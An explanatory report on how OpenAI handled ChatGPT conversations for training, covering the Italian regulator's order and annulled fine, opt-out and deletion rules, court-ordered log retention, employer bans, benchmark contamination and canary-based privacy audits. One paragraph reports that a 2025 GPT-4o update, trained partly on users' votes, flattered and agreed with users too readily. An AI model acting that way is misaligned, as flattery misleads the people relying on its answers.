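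Another condition concerned the legal basis for training. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a company can process personal data only on one of a fixed set of legal grounds. One is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person. This can cover running the model on a user's question, since OpenAI can't answer the question otherwise. It is much harder to apply to training, because OpenAI can answer a question without using it to train later models.

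The Garante told OpenAI to stop using a contract as its legal basis for training and to use either consent or "legitimate interest" instead. Under legitimate interest, a company can use personal data for a good reason of its own, but that reason must be weighed against the person's rights, and the person can object. In its privacy policy of June 2023, OpenAI gave a contract as its basis for providing the service and legitimate interest as its basis for training its models.

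The setting that OpenAI introduced on 25 April turned off chat history and training together. OpenAI would keep conversations held with history off for 30 days, during which it could review them for abuse, and then delete them. The setting did not cover earlier conversations, and users could not use it to keep new chats out of training while still saving them in their history.

OpenAI introduced the setting three days before it restored ChatGPT in Italy, so the Italian order may well have sped up its release. But the order can't have been why OpenAI first let users opt out, because the opt-out form was already in its terms of 14 March, before both the order and the fault.

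### The fine and its annulment

The inquiry continued after the service returned. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) dates the Garante's formal notice of objections to 29 January 2024. The Garante decided that November to fine OpenAI €15 million and published the decision on 20 December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quotes the Garante's finding that OpenAI had processed users' personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis".

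The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 exposure, had not told people enough about its use of their data, had no proper age checks, and had not run the required publicity campaign. It ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. The Court of Rome suspended it on 21 March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

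According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court decided the case on which country's regulator was responsible. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a main establishment in the European Union deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that establishment is on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such establishment when it released ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. That was seventeen days after the Garante's notice of objections and almost nine months before the Garante's decision.

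The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only its files on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's privacy regulators work together. According to the opinion, a company that gains a main establishment during an investigation is covered by the one-stop shop from then on, and any undecided case moves to the new lead regulator. The court also objected that, under the Garante's argument, an authority would have to judge what kind of violation had occurred before it knew whether it could judge the case. Regulators in other countries had already passed their files on ChatGPT to Ireland.

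The court's full reasoning, published on 28 May according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), shows that it considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments. It neither upheld nor rejected the finding that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training on users' data. The Cross-Border Data Forum was therefore wrong when it wrote, the day after the ruling, that the court had overturned the substance of the decision. ADVANT Nctm expected the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, which were still open as of June 2026.

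### The rules in 2026

OpenAI's basic division from March 2023 is still in place:

| | End of April 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT accounts | OpenAI may train on chats unless the user opts out | The same |
| Ways to opt out | A form, or a setting that also turns off chat history | A training setting, a privacy portal, or temporary chats |
| API | No training unless the customer opts in | The same |
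| ChatGPT for businesses and schools | Not yet offered | No training by default |
| Deleting chats | No removal of specific prompts, according to the FAQ | Deletion of individual chats within 30 days, with exceptions |

The default now affects far more people. ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). The paper also observes that researchers have paid less attention to how developers use chats than to the data developers collect from the web.

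OpenAI is now more specific about feedback. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. For example, if someone who has opted out spends an hour asking about a divorce, then asks for a soup recipe and gives the recipe a thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the messages about the divorce too. The document also says that OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data.

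Opting out also doesn't stop people at OpenAI from reading a chat. OpenAI's account of how it handles consumer data lists four reasons authorised staff and outside contractors may look at conversations: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving models. Opting out removes only the last reason. OpenAI still asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review.

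OpenAI still promises developers that it won't train on their API data, a rule it dates to 1 March 2023. It keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Some customers can get approval to have their content left out of these logs.

### Deletion and the court orders

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, promises to remove a deleted chat from the company's systems within 30 days, with several exceptions. One exception is text that OpenAI has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the user's account for training, so deleting the original chat does not remove that copy. Deletion also doesn't undo any earlier training on the chat, because that training has already changed the model's weights.

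Another exception applies when the law requires OpenAI to keep data, and it can be broad. In a copyright case against OpenAI in New York, The New York Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete.

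If a user deleted a chat on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have removed it by the beginning of July. Under the order, it had to keep the chat in separate storage. Chats that OpenAI had already permanently deleted, for example in 2023, were still gone. But if a user had kept a chat from December 2022 and deleted it in the summer of 2025, OpenAI had to preserve that too.

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already set aside. In June 2026, its help site still had a notice that "recent legal developments" might affect how long it kept data from some services.

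In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and email addresses makes it harder to tell who wrote a chat, but details people describe, such as a rare illness in a small town, can still identify them.

Opting out of training did not exempt a user's conversations from either order, because the opt-out covers only their use in improving OpenAI's models. The sample covered conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so it could include some from ChatGPT's first weeks. The notices people clicked through at that time mentioned review by OpenAI's AI trainers but not by lawyers for companies suing OpenAI.

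## Did users' conversations reach the model, and could outsiders tell?

OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 that it had used data from ChatGPT conversations in training GPT-4. It did not say which conversations, and outsiders could not tell from the model's answers whether theirs were included. Many warnings about ChatGPT absorbing secrets came from confusing different meanings of "learning".

### Four meanings of "learning"

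Suppose an engineer tells ChatGPT that her company's next phone has the code name Heron. Someone who says that ChatGPT "learned" the name could mean any of four things:

| What could happen | In the example | Status by the end of April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uses earlier messages in the same chat | Its next answer calls the phone Heron | Documented |
| OpenAI stores the chat | A reviewer at OpenAI reads about Heron | Documented |
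| OpenAI trains a later version on selected chats | A model released months later might know the name | Documented for GPT-4 |
| The model changes while people use it | A stranger asks about the phone that afternoon and gets the name | Mistaken |

Many people believed that the model changed as it was used. gHacks' *Why Amazon doesn’t want its employees talking to ChatGPT* described such models as "constantly iterating on themselves", with users' prompts as the newest training data. Penn guessed that OpenAI collected data for a while, retrained the model and released a new version about once a month. Judging by OpenAI's release notes, he had the timing roughly right. But replacing a model every few weeks is very different from changing it with each message, and OpenAI didn't mention in the notes what data it used for the updates.

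The clearest correction at the time came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 14 March 2023. David C and Paul J explained in *ChatGPT and large language models* that a language model does not automatically add what people type to what it can tell others. They also warned that the provider stores the queries, which "will almost certainly be used for developing the LLM service or model". McKay's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reports that OpenAI later made a similar point about its API, stating that the models had finished training and did not update in real time.

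### How conversations reached GPT-4

OpenAI described what it did with users' text in the safety part of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

OpenAI taught GPT-4 when to refuse using a large collection of harmful and harmless requests. Most came from "production traffic (with consent from users)", meaning text that people had typed into its products. Software and human reviewers sorted these prompts into categories. GPT-4 then wrote new answers to them, and a separate GPT-4 classifier graded each answer using a written rubric that distinguished, for example, plain refusals from evasive ones. The grade became part of the reward in PPO. OpenAI did not explain how users had consented. For users of the ChatGPT website, consent probably meant accepting the terms and not opting out.

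To reduce false statements, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual, along with further comparisons by labelers, to train the reward model. Together with OpenAI's other measures, this raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. OpenAI didn't measure how much the users' flags contributed. On its GPT-4 product page, OpenAI also credited feedback from ChatGPT users with improving the model's behaviour.

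OpenAI used another 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and the API only to compare models, not to train GPT-4. Labelers read each prompt with one answer from GPT-4 and one from an earlier GPT-3.5 model, and preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. For the people who wrote those prompts, "reviewed by our AI trainers" meant that a stranger judged the answers.

The training that OpenAI described would not easily lead a model to reveal a secret from a prompt. PPO changes the probability of an answer $y$ given a prompt $x$, but does not train the model to write $x$. If the engineer's message were among the prompts, PPO would train GPT-4 to reply to it, but not to produce the name Heron unprompted. GPT-4 could still learn the name if the answers repeated it. The flagged conversations were used to train the reward model, which outputs only a score.

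Fine-tuning a model directly on conversations is riskier. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) tested this on chatbots that handled tasks such as bookings and had been fine-tuned to write a structured record of each user's request. When the researchers gave no hint from the original conversation, up to 67% of the individual values they extracted, such as phone numbers, were real training data, as were up to 26% of the complete records. When they supplied part of a record, these maximums rose to 100% for values and over 70% for records. OpenAI's policy allowed it to fine-tune directly on ChatGPT conversations, but the GPT-4 report doesn't show that it did.

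There is better evidence that users can change a model's manner. OpenAI reported that its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a later ChatGPT model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI thought the new reward, combined with other changes, may have contributed.

### The Amazon warning

In December 2022, Amazon employees were asking in an internal chat channel whether they could use ChatGPT at work. A company lawyer told them not to give it confidential information, including code they were working on. According to Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023), she said OpenAI might use their text to train a later version, whose output might then resemble Amazon's confidential information. She added, "I've already seen instances where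 its output closely matches existing material".

This became the best-known evidence that ChatGPT was leaking what people told it. But the lawyer's worry about training concerned a future version, and she did not say that employees' chats had caused the matches she had seen or that the "existing material" was confidential. The article gives no example of a match.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Business Insider paraphrased her as saying that answers looked similar to internal Amazon data. OECD's *Amazon Warns Employees Against Sharing Confidential Data with ChatGPT* (2023), a machine-written summary, presented the resemblance as fact. Gizmodo later wrote that the data resembled Amazon code and that Amazon had banned ChatGPT. At the time of the original report, employees could still open the site on a work device by clicking past a warning.

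There are at least five ways an answer could have matched something inside Amazon, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Would the match appear in a new chat? | Could it include material from 2022? | Could it include arbitrary internal names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee had pasted the material into the same chat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon had published similar text | Yes | Rarely | Only published ones |
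| The material had leaked onto the web earlier | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| The answer was generic | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI had trained on employees' chats | Yes, after an update | Yes | Yes |

"Rarely" reflects the base model's knowledge cutoff in 2021.

A generic answer is easy to mistake for a leak. One employee gave ChatGPT some of Amazon's interview questions for a programming job, and it solved several correctly. Its solutions may well have looked like those in Amazon's files, since standard programming problems tend to have a few standard solutions. An arbitrary detail would be much stronger evidence of a leak. If an internal system's name were eight random letters, the odds of ChatGPT guessing it would be about one in 209 billion ($26^8$).

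The timing also makes it less likely that the model had been trained on employees' chats. If the lawyer wrote in December, OpenAI had logged only one model update since the launch, dated 15 December. An employee would have had to paste the material in the first two weeks, and OpenAI would have had to select it, train on it and release the result by then. The model would also have had to memorise the material well enough to reproduce it. If the lawyer wrote in January, there would have been a little more time, because OpenAI updated the model again on 9 January.

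Amazon could have checked by searching the web for the matching passage, finding out when it was written, and repeating the question from an account where nobody had entered company material. It published no results of any such check. Its spokesperson did not respond to Business Insider, and OpenAI referred the reporters to its FAQ. Published text or a generic answer is the most likely explanation, but nobody can rule out other explanations without an example.

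The linguist Emily Bender, whom Business Insider also interviewed, asked whether people would be able to extract company secrets from ChatGPT after a few months of widespread use. OpenAI said it removed personal information from the data it used, but Bender pointed out that this probably didn't cover a company's intellectual property.

### Samsung and employers' bans

The Samsung case is better documented than Amazon's, but it involved text entered into ChatGPT rather than text it produced. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 768* ("Incident 768") dates Samsung's decision to allow ChatGPT to 11 March 2023 and the first press report of a leak to 30 March. Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality* for Economist Korea, reported that the decision covered the company's semiconductor division.

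Cybersecurity Dive summarised three incidents from the Korean report. One employee pasted faulty source code from a program for downloading equipment measurements into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another asked it to improve code that identified defective equipment. A third transcribed a meeting recording and asked for minutes.

Samsung responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, which is about 25 lines of code at 40 characters a line, or around 340 Korean characters in the most common encoding. The limit would have prevented pasting in a whole meeting transcript at once, but a password or a short formula would still fit.

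By early May, Samsung had gone further and banned chatbots. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reported that the ban covered company computers, tablets and phones, and that Samsung was said to be building its own tools for translation, summaries and programming. According to Fortune (2023), Samsung warned that employees who broke the ban could face punishment up to dismissal, but described the ban as temporary.

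According to a machine translation of Jeong's article, the programs had been entered "as learning data for American companies". OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the programs, but these reports don't show that it did, or that anyone retrieved Samsung's code from ChatGPT.

The ban made sense anyway, because Samsung lost control of the text as soon as OpenAI stored it. David C and Paul J had warned that stored queries could leak, that hackers could steal them, and that a company with different views on privacy could buy the provider. Opting out of training didn't remove these risks, because OpenAI still stored the chats for a time.

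Employers also had legal reasons for caution. In February, the law firm Debevoise (2023) cited OpenAI's FAQ when it advised companies to consider a ChatGPT policy. It noted that companies sharing customers' personal information with ChatGPT might have to notify those customers, get their consent or let them opt out. Those duties could arise whether or not OpenAI trained on the data.

### Test questions as training data

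Researchers test language models on questions with known answers. If a model has already trained on those questions, a high score may show only that it memorized them, a problem known as data contamination. In early 2023, researchers usually had to test ChatGPT by pasting their questions into its website. Doing so gave OpenAI the right to train on them.

*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) examined a case of this in stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against something. In one tweet from the data, the writer wishes that young American women could be proud of the first woman president, and the correct label for the tweet's stance on Hillary Clinton is "favor".

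Zhang, Ding and colleagues gave ChatGPT tweets from two public test sets, SemEval-2016 and P-Stance, for *How would Stance Detection Techniques Evolve after the Launch of ChatGPT?*, a paper posted on 30 December 2022. If OpenAI then trained on their queries, later versions should do better on the same tweets. Aiyappa and colleagues therefore gave 860 of the SemEval tweets to two later versions.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "favor" labels that are right) with recall (the share of the truly favourable tweets that it finds):

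$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If ChatGPT labels 100 tweets "favor" and 80 of them are right, out of 120 favourable tweets in all, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. The table averages the F1 scores for "favor" and "against", on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Version of ChatGPT | Hillary Clinton | Feminist movement | Legal abortion | Average |
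|---|---|---|---|---|
| December (from Zhang and colleagues) | 78.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 70.0 |
| 30 January | 86.9 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 78.7 |
| 13 February, for subscribers | 81.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 71.9 |

The January score is almost nine points above December's, which could be explained by contamination or by a general improvement in the model. Most of the gain was gone two weeks later. Chance alone could move a score on 860 tweets by roughly three points, so the February rise of 1.9 points is very weak evidence for either explanation.

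The way the researchers collected the answers could also explain part of the January result. ChatGPT accepted only about 40 queries an hour, so they entered the tweets by hand over many sittings and mostly used one chat per sitting. The earlier tweets and answers were then in the prompt, which might have helped. For February they used an unofficial program that opened a new chat for each tweet. If the earlier tweets did help, ChatGPT was "learning" within a chat, and the higher score says nothing about its training data. (Aiyappa and colleagues cite another study that found little effect from this, on different data.)

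Zhang and colleagues had exposed P-Stance to ChatGPT at the same time, but ChatGPT's average score on it rose only from 81.5 to 81.8 between December and February. A large gain from training on their queries would probably have appeared there too, although a score that starts higher has less room to rise.

The December baseline is also doubtful. Aiyappa and colleagues had to guess which kinds of average Zhang and colleagues had reported. In a later revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had updated the results to a March 2023 version of the model, but 11 of the 12 scores that Aiyappa and colleagues had used as the December baseline are unchanged to the decimal. A different version is unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so one of the dates is probably wrong. If the scores came from March, the comparison has no December baseline.

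The queries contained the tweets but not the correct labels, so OpenAI could have obtained only the tweets from them. Training on unlabelled text from a test can still improve scores, but usually by less than training on the answers. Aiyappa and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's labelers might have written or ranked answers to such queries, which would have supplied something close to the missing labels. Their study shows why a test of ChatGPT was hard to trust, but they concluded that their results could neither prove nor disprove contamination.

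### Counting the exposed questions

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, measured how much test material researchers had sent to OpenAI. They searched academic databases and conference proceedings for work from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They found 255 papers, 212 of which contained a relevant evaluation.

Balloccu and colleagues counted a paper as leaking data if its researchers had used ChatGPT's website, since OpenAI's policy allowed training on website conversations but not on API data. Ninety papers, about 42% of those they reviewed, met this criterion. The researchers could have opted out, but there was no sign that any of them did. Most of these papers dated from before the API opened in March 2023, though some researchers kept using the website until September, often because it was free.

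For each paper, they recorded which datasets the researchers had used and how many examples from each. When several papers had used the same dataset, they counted only the largest amount, so uses of 100 and 1,000 examples counted as 1,000. The total was 4,714,753 examples from 263 datasets. They classed 142 datasets as almost completely exposed, with more than 95% of the examples sent to OpenAI, and 66 as less than 5% exposed.

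The total could be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had used the whole dataset unless their paper mentioned sampling. The average is about 52,000 examples per paper. At one example per query and the 40 queries an hour that Aiyappa and colleagues could make, testing that many would take 55 days without a break. Many of the papers mentioned using unofficial programs that could send queries automatically, but some researchers may have tested only a sample without saying so.

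It could also be too low, because it leaves out unpublished experiments, prompts that researchers tried before their final test, and data sent through the API before OpenAI changed its policy on 1 March 2023.

In this study, "leaked" means that OpenAI received the data and was allowed to train on it. Leaked data did not necessarily contaminate the model, since OpenAI may not have trained on it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that OpenAI selected one website conversation in 1,000 for training. A team that pasted in an 860-question test, one question per chat, would have leaked the whole test, but on average fewer than one question would have reached the training data.

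Balloccu and colleagues thought it very likely that OpenAI would continue pretraining on users' text. This was a guess, and the GPT-4 report describes different uses of that text. Their argument is stronger for papers whose researchers included correct answers in their prompts, because any training on those prompts would have included the answers. Some of the exposed datasets had never been published, so OpenAI may have been the only organisation besides their authors to have them.

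### What would settle the question

One test is to plant unique text, known as a canary. A user could invent 1,000 similar sentences about imaginary people, choose one at random, paste it into many chats and keep the other 999 secret. After the next update, the user would check how probable the model found each sentence. If the model hadn't trained on the planted sentence, that sentence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. A negative result would mean much less, since OpenAI might have trained on other chats, or on the planted ones without the model memorising the sentence. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which ChatGPT's website didn't provide.

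Developers can run such tests much more easily. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends adding canaries to the same training run that produces the released model. A language model writes the canaries so that they resemble users' data but remain unique. The experiments used Google's open model Gemma 3, fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron.

Canaries that depend on memorised text work poorly when the training is reinforcement learning, which mostly changes how a model responds. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, therefore planted a habit instead. In their method, an auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks questions about them, and gives good ratings to answers with an odd feature, such as a particular row of emoji. If the developer trains on those conversations with the documents included, the model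 should become slightly more likely to produce the emoji whenever it receives the marker. The auditor measures

$$s = E\left[\log p(m \mid d_{\text{marked}}, q, y) - \log p(m \mid d_{\text{clean}}, q, y)\right]$$

where $m$ is the odd feature, $d$ the document, $q$ the question and $y$ the beginning of an answer. If the marker raises the probability of the emoji from 0.010% to 0.015%, the difference is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The auditor averages this over many documents that were not used in training.

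The researchers trained 100 models on each of two datasets, half of them with the documents and half without. With canaries in 1% of the training examples, the test correctly flagged 67% of the models trained with the documents on one dataset and 60% on the other. It also wrongly flagged about 10% of the models trained without them. Because half the models had been trained with the documents, 87% of the flags on the first dataset were correct. If only one developer in ten broke its promise, that share would fall to 43%.

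Getting canaries into 1% of the training data would also be hard with a service as large as ChatGPT. If OpenAI picked conversations at random from 100 million, an auditor would need to have written a million of them. The auditor would need fewer if OpenAI favoured conversations with ratings. Chen and colleagues tested simulated training, not a real company's service, and checked only whether a developer had used the documents. Even the models they counted as innocent of this were trained on users' questions and the answers.

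Another approach is to get the model to reproduce its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompts a model with only the markers that open a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and the result is often very similar to one from its later training. This method doesn't carry over directly to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's servers add the markers and users can't control them. The researchers could also compare the output with the training data, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT.

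Comparing versions could work if researchers prepared before an update. They could write new questions, paste a random half into ChatGPT and keep the rest private, then test both halves on the old and new versions through the API, where OpenAI doesn't train on the questions by default. If the score rose by eight points on the pasted half and six on the private half, exposure would account for about two points of the gain and general improvement for the other six. Aiyappa and colleagues had no such control group. SemEval's tweets about atheism and climate change, which Zhang and colleagues had not reported testing, might have served as one, but there were no December scores for them, and OpenAI had already replaced the model.

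The most direct way to tell whether OpenAI trained on a particular conversation would be to search its training records, which someone with access could do. Chat logs, such as the sample a New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over, record what people wrote but don't show whether OpenAI trained on it. OpenAI's current help page about training doesn't give users a way to find out whether it has trained on their conversations.
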